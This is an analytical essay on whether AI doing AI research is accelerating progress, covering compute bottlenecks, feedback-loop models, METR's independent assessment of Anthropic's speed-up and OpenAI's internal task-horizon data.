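AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the amount of computing power is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might just end up waiting for chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. In the simplest model with two inputs, doubling the researchers alone would then multiply research effort by only $2^{1/3}$, a 26% increase. This cuts the effective $r$ to a third, so even their highest central estimate of $r$ falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

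Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Research effort then doubles, and the condition for super-exponential progress is again that $r$ is above 1.

AI that does AI research can make progress super-exponential if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best. The number of these large tests depends on how the company divides its chips between research and the final training run, and better algorithms help research and the final run equally.

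In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, even unlimited researchers can raise research effort only to a ceiling.

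As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more compute per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But their models were also growing, so each realistic test needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory rules out a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

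The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that if the true ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

If there is a ceiling, its height depends heavily on the elasticity. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of both Forethought reports, discusses an example in which unlimited superintelligent AI researchers speed up software progress about 30-fold. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83 if compute and researchers start with equal weight. The ceiling would be only twofold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 512-fold at 0.9. One critic doubts that such formulas mean much so far from today's conditions. Applied to a laboratory with a single slow researcher,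 the same formula would imply that billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only about 30 times as fast.

Even a 30-fold ceiling would allow a large burst of progress. Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and that efficiency has been doubling every six months. With 30 times the effort, the next five doublings would take about nine months instead of 30 months. By then ideas would be about 30 times harder to find, so growth would be back at its old rate. Anyone who measured progress halfway through this one-off jump could easily mistake it for an explosion.

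### While people still do part of the work

Partial automation has a ceiling even when compute is plentiful. Suppose a project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI makes a share $a$ of the work instantaneous. The rest takes as long as before, so the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

If AI does 20% of the work, the speed-up is at most 1.25x. The limit rises to 1.67x at 40%, 2.5x at 60% and 5x at 80%.

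The steps in automation are equal, but the gains in research speed rise with each step, from 25% to 33%, 50% and 100%. If AI took over another fifth of the original work every year, research effort would grow faster each year, and progress could be super-exponential for a time while people still did some of the research. Once AI's share of the work stopped rising, the speed-up would stop growing too. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, and growth would drift back towards the rate that growth in staff and chips can support.

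For the acceleration to last, people's share of the work has to keep shrinking, but it never has to reach zero. In Tadepalli's model, growth becomes hyperbolic if two conditions hold:

- The efficiency of running AI has to improve fast enough, which is the condition that $r$ is above 1. Without this, companies would be spreading a nearly fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.
- AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise those tasks hold up everything else, however cheap AI labour becomes.

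To estimate how fast automation is advancing, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. Both conditions require a value above 1. By this estimate, the first barely holds, at 1.07, and the second holds comfortably, at 3.45.

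Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and growth became hyperbolic in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the variance in the outcome, more than any other source.

The 60% figure is shaky because METR's tasks are not a sample of an AI company's workload. A more serious problem is that the model leaves out compute for experiments. It therefore shows only that AI labour might be enough for an explosion if the need for experiments doesn't limit progress, and the evidence on whether it does is no better than Whitfill and Wu's.

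### Is today's feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the existing feedback from AI to AI research. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people use it for any such feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth. They ask instead whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing.

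They follow an improvement once around a loop with three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. From the way the ECI rises with training compute, they estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
2. More capable AI increases research effort. This is the link they know least about.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. They set $r$ at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year.

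The strength of the loop is the product of the responses at its three links, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1. With their values for the first and third links, the product reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

They then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is well below 15%.

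On their numbers, better algorithms add about seven ECI points a year. If each point raises research effort by 9%, a year's gains would multiply effort by about 1.9. But effort has had to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If the number of staff and chips stopped growing, AI's contribution would be too small to make up for the lost growth, and progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is too high. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and making staff more productive doesn't speed up research proportionally when the research also needs compute. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per ECI point.

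But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 1.1 times as productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The later points would then have been worth about 16% each, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much more the company uses AI in its research, but not how much faster the research goes.

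The result also depends on how quickly algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If only that figure changed, better algorithms would add 15 ECI points a year and raise research effort 3.7-fold, more than enough to make progress super-exponential. But the threefold figure fits the index better. The ECI has risen by about 15 points a year in total since 2024, so the tenfold figure would mean that larger training runs contributed nothing.

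A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At 9% per point its strength is about 0.56, so each gain in the growth of efficiency eventually brings another 0.56 times as large, then 0.31, and so on. The sum is

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.56} \approx 2.3.$$

If staff and chips keep growing as before, algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help, or only 1.2 times as fast at 3% per point. In both cases growth would settle at a new steady rate, which is a trend break. Growth would become super-exponential only if the feedback loop kept getting stronger.

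### Where the feedback could run out

The feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve.

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty,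 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can take only the low-hanging ones.

If agents can find only the easy improvements, running more copies of them won't help for long. But more capable models may find harder ones, so METR's result doesn't rule out a stronger feedback loop through better models. METR's agents also started from code that people had already heavily optimised, which left few easy gains.

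Some algorithmic advances may need more computing power to be useful. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. If only those other changes were possible on fixed chips, $r$ would be about 0.1, and there would be no explosion.

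That is probably too pessimistic. Researchers may have found so many ideas that suit large models because companies kept buying more chips and wanted such ideas. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for different kinds of ideas, though nobody knows how many they would find.

In practice compute is still growing, and better AI helps pay for it by bringing in revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues include this second feedback loop in their theory but leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly. It could push the total feedback over the threshold even if the research loop alone were too weak. A later section discusses how long compute can keep growing at its present pace.

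AI might also get better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. Companies can check automatically whether a program trains a model faster, but not whether AI has good judgment about an unfamiliar problem. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked abilities than across the board. METR's time horizon would probably show such an acceleration early, since most of its tasks are narrow and easily checked.

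Two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" in their note for METR. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. So the finding that today's loop is too weak gives us little evidence about a loop with much better AI.

### From hyperbolic growth to an S-curve

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, discusses the same feedback over a longer period. It starts from an estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. Each year, chips provide 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to about 11.

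If each new ability takes several times more compute than the last, steady exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues think capability growth could be anywhere between linear and exponential. They see AI doing AI research as the one factor that could in principle make it super-exponential, and even hyperbolic.

They consider sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since frictions usually bend such a curve into an S-curve. Nobody knows where those frictions will set in, they say, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They recommend tracking how much of the research AI does and looking for the frictions directly.

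Their figures also show why a faster research loop would at first have only a partial effect on overall progress. On a log scale, a threefold gain from algorithms is just under half of a tenfold gain in effective compute. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while chip spending and hardware improvement continued as before, total growth would rise by only about 48%. If the time horizon's growth sped up by the same proportion, its doubling time would fall from four months to about 2.7. After a year the horizon would have grown about 22-fold instead of eightfold, a difference that might be detectable even with METR's imprecise measurements. But one year of data couldn't show whether the growth rate had risen once or was still rising.

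## Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, and is AI the cause?

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast as they did in the previous year and a half, at least on tasks that are easy to specify and grade. AI may well have caused most of the speedup, but the evidence for that is weaker, and much of it is secret. Both findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Even if both are right, they describe a trend break, and the data can't yet show whether progress is still accelerating.

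### What METR could see and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

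The records covered models Anthropic had not released. Outsiders usually date progress by product launches, but a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the useful date for an unreleased model is the day most employees could start using it. METR didn't ask to try these models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

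METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

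Bot Mutiny mentions two further weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes use the same kind of statistical model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's description of the method for Claude Mythos Preview, the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI and ECI scores can't be compared directly. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight segments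 to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

| Estimate | Growth after October 2025 as a multiple of growth before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the system card of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
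| METR's overall judgment | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, its figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes the newer unreleased models. METR's team did not all agree on the overall judgment, which rests partly on evidence the public can't see.

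The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because it can stretch one part of the scale more than another. Stretching only the top would raise the later slope but not the earlier one. If a point at the top of the scale represented half as much progress as a point lower down, the 1.9-fold acceleration would disappear. The risk of distortion is greatest for the newest models because they already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, so the measured gaps between them depend largely on the remaining hard tests.

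The estimated speedup is 1.4 when the fit includes all developers' models, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's alone. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that its own models give a more reliable trend. If growth after October 2025 is about the same in both fits, the earlier slope must be about a third steeper for the whole industry than for Anthropic alone, since 1.9/1.4 is about 1.36.

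Epoch AI's public index shows even less acceleration, because its slope has hardly changed since 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the two indices differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. Such tasks are also easy to check, and Epoch AI had already warned that the 2024 speed-up might not extend to work that is hard to check.

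I would therefore treat 1.9 as a fair description of Anthropic's own record on such tasks and use a lower figure for the frontier as a whole, because the doubling comes from Anthropic's private tests and its competitors' public scores don't show it.

### Why training compute is not the explanation

Faster growth in training compute can by itself make a company's models improve faster. Steady growth in compute would not explain the acceleration, because it was already raising scores before October 2025. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas and is confident that faster scaling did not cause the acceleration.

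On the Google DeepMind figures in the previous section, physical compute grows about 3.75-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of their product. Compute alone could then have raised capability growth to 1.9 times its old rate only by growing about 33-fold in a year. METR could hardly have missed that in the company's records, although readers can't check them.

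With compute ruled out, algorithms and data must account for all of the acceleration. On these figures they supply just under half of the growth, so they would have to improve about three times as fast as before to raise total growth to 1.9 times its earlier rate. A threefold speedup is a more surprising claim than a doubling. METR's team had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends so much on compute that other inputs would need to grow remarkably to cause one.

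METR's finding is about training compute. Anthropic may also have used much more compute for experiments, which would be an ordinary increase in research spending, or for running AI agents that write code and analyse results, which is part of how AI speeds up research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

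If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, that factor is about 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3 times, and about 2.1 if it is three times.

AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life". Another employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

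The most dramatic numbers come from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from how fast the company makes progress.

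There are good reasons to doubt even the smaller numbers. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring. Taken literally, this means the company gains as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely. Kwa (2026), however, uses Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

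The table combines such gains with the earlier estimates of how research works to show how fast total progress would be compared with no help from AI. We assume that doubling research effort would double the speed of algorithmic progress, before ideas get harder to find, and likewise for other increases. We also assume that compute keeps growing at the same rate.

| Staff productivity | If staff supply a third of research effort | If they supply half |
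|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.1 |

For AI to have contributed a factor of 1.7 to the speedup, as in METR's central estimates, productivity gains would therefore have to be near those in the October poll, unless experiments limit research less than the table assumes. If the true gain is two to four times, AI's factor would be closer to the bottom of METR's range. The 80% figure could still be right, because AI might also help researchers choose better experiments or run them with less compute. But the public evidence on productivity supports a moderate effect of AI better than it supports a doubling.

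METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to progress in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details. Finding no bottlenecks to further progress also doesn't show that there are none to further acceleration. METR calls another speed-up a significant risk, but doesn't say that it will happen.

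### Was Anthropic only catching up?

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started late on reasoning models and has been catching up. A company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. METR raises a related concern, listing Anthropic's unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons METR may be overestimating the acceleration.

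Catching up probably explains some of the speed-up, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic would have had to start about 11 months behind to progress at 1.9 times the normal rate for a year by catching up alone. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. Closing a three-month gap over a year would raise the rate to only 1.25 times normal.

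The timing also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about five months after OpenAI's preview of o1. If the catching up began then, it started eight months before the break that METR measures and should have raised the slope before the break as well as after it.

The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models helps correct for catching up, because a slow start at one company has less effect on an industry-wide trend. It suggests that catching up might account for only about half of the measured acceleration.

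### A single jump with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview came from a larger training run than its predecessors. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, argues that the larger run produced a one-off jump and that, without the jump, progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

Anthropic's own scores gave this reading some support in the spring. The company fitted a line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which is five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the line. We might expect it to have scored higher if Mythos had already made Anthropic's research much faster. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic could improve its best model.

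A jump and a trend break were almost impossible to distinguish at that stage. If the slope had risen in October 2025 to 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points per year, a model released in April 2026 would have been about 6 points above the old line, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. Later models should have stayed about 5.8 points above the line after a single jump, but should have been about 12 points above it by October 2026 if the slope had become steeper.

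METR had scores for those later models, and Brinsa reports that the scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a one-time jump. He grants that someone who looked only at public models could see such a jump at Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged.

The two readings could both be partly right. The old trend would have added 13.6 points in a year, and growth at 1.9 times that rate adds about 26. If 5.8 of those came from one unusually large training run, the other 20 are still about 1.5 times what the old trend would have added, which is close to Ord's figure. I think this combination is more plausible than either reading alone. It is consistent with METR's finding on compute, because one large run can arrive early without any lasting change in how fast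 training compute grows.

### More money and more people

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to growth in spending and other inputs. More researchers, more data and more experiments would improve algorithms faster even if AI contributed nothing. METR accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025.

This can explain the acceleration only if inputs grew faster than before. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort was already tripling every year. In the simplest version of their model, effort would have to grow more than ninefold in a year for algorithms to be improving three times as fast at the end of the year as at the start.

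Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to pay for a large increase in spending. Todd estimates that it grows about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But he describes this as Anthropic's longer-term trend, so it began before October 2025. If extra money were the main cause of the speed-up, we would also expect training compute to have grown faster, since it is one of the main things the money buys, but METR found that it hadn't.

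Hiring could still have mattered more than revenue suggests, because a few excellent researchers can make a large difference. METR saw data on headcount and on which staff contributed to which advances, but readers can't use these to separate the effect of new people from the effect of AI. These effects also overlap, since a new researcher working with a strong AI system may achieve more than they would have a year earlier.

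### Anthropic's own statements and its threshold

Anthropic has raised its estimate of its own acceleration during 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. How much AI speeds up research therefore affects what Anthropic has to do, as well as how investors and forecasters see the company.

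In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose size and question wording meant it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

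Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The speedup is measured against the same work done without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

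The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

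The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Later figures measured the growth of the AECI. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's assessment gave 1.9. On 5 November McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that the company would report in the coming weeks on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood in relation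 to its policy.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it has depends partly on whether the threshold refers to the overall pace of progress or to the effect of AI alone. METR's central estimate is a factor of two for the overall pace and about 1.7 for AI's effect, because some of the acceleration has other causes. With so much uncertainty, a company that waits for proof that it has crossed such a threshold will almost certainly find out late.

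### One steeper slope or a slope that keeps rising?

A doubled slope on the AECI means faster exponential growth in quantities like the time horizon. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the ECI is that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If the same were true of the AECI, the old slope of 13.6 points a year would double the horizon every 4.4 months and the new one every 2.3 months. The horizon would then grow 36-fold in a year instead of about sevenfold. Growth would be much faster, but it would still be exponential if the doubling time stayed at 2.3 months.

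The table uses Anthropic's old slope to show how many points the company's best model would gain after October 2025 under each possibility. In the last row, the slope starts at its old value and rises steadily to 2.8 times that value after a year, so its average over the year is also 1.9 times the old slope.

| | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 7 | 14 | 20 | 27 |
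| One jump of 5.8 points with Mythos Preview | 13 | 19 | 26 | 33 |
| One break, to 1.9 times the old slope | 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 |
| Slope that keeps rising | 10 | 26 | 48 | 76 |

The single break and the rising slope give the same result in October 2026. Six months earlier they differ by only three points, about the error Epoch AI reports for a single model on its own index. METR's main fit can't distinguish them either, because it allows only one bend.

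Within a few weeks, the published estimates of growth since October 2025 went from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9. This doesn't necessarily mean that the slope is still rising, because all three estimates measure growth from the same date and the last one includes models that the others left out. Over a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is less than three points, so one or two high scores could produce it.

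METR's remark that some growth rates seem to have increased again recently is better evidence for a rising slope. METR lists this as a reason it may be underestimating the acceleration. Its view of the causes also suggests a rising slope. If AI contributed little in late 2025 and most of the acceleration a year later, AI's contribution has been growing, and the total acceleration should be growing too unless the other causes have shrunk just as quickly. But the 80% share is a guess, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on individual growth rates.

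The staff polls add little support. The self-reported productivity multiplier rose from about four in the spring to 12 in October, tripling in roughly six months. At the new slope, the AECI would have risen by about 13 points over that period, so self-reported productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the same figure from earlier data, and it is below the 15% at which they expect the feedback to sustain itself. The comparison is rough because the spring survey and the Slack polls asked people in different ways, and the two indices are not interchangeable. Still, it doesn't suggest that each improvement in AI now helps research more than the last one did.

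Models that Anthropic finishes by April 2027 should provide a much better test. If the slope has been rising as in the last row of the table, they will score about nine points above the line for a single break, which is three times the usual error in one score. If they score close to that line, Anthropic will have had one large trend break, and its growth will be faster than before but still exponential.

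## Does real work inside the laboratories show the same acceleration?

OpenAI's records of its own research work show fast growth but no clear acceleration. Between March and October 2026, the length of research task that its AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every five months, a little more slowly than on METR's benchmark. The agents also fail on everyday tasks much shorter than the benchmark tasks they pass. Anthropic reports a far steeper rise in the share of research that its AI leads, but a share can rise sharply even when ability improves steadily.

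### Why benchmark gains may not carry over

Benchmark tasks are mostly well specified and easy to check. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, that goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR's own results suggest that the difference between test tasks and ordinary work matters. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that in METR's original tests, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resemble ordinary work. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

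The choice of tasks could exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. METR explained in January that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If designers can guess which tasks AI will learn next, benchmark results will improve faster than success at work in general. METR also mentioned that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so task length may be a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of paid work.

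### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses real requests that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the requests by how long a person would probably have taken. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people doing the tasks. It left out requests with uncertain outcomes and omitted chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

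From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months of the data, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
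|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate between 23% and 35% more than doubled in seven months.

We can estimate the horizons at other success rates by fitting METR's curve to these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

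| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four numbers can therefore support a claim of very fast growth or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen. The 80% row is the least reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If the October figures had been 48% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 30 minutes and its doubling time just under six months.

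The doubling times differ because the success curve became flatter. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, but in October it cut them by only 37%. If the flattening comes from progress on long tasks, it is one of the signs we would expect under the infinite-horizon argument. But two groups of tasks are too few to establish this, and the mix of tasks may differ between them. Some tasks, such as watching a training run, can take a person hours without being difficult.

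These figures also can't show acceleration, because two dates give only one growth rate.

### Horizons of minutes instead of hours

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from such data that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in AI research. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are about nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

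Naam adjusted the figure in OpenAI's data upward because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from broken tools, rather than from the agent's lack of ability.

Such failures affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose that 10% of requests are impossible for anyone. On the October curve above, leaving them out would lengthen the 50% horizon by about a third, from 2.2 hours to 3.0, but would double the 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to 32. (The 16 minutes on that curve matches Naam's figure by chance, since his already includes an adjustment.)

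We also don't know how often a capable colleague would complete the same requests. METR's human participants had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so people's 80% horizon on vague requests from a busy researcher might also be far below a working day.

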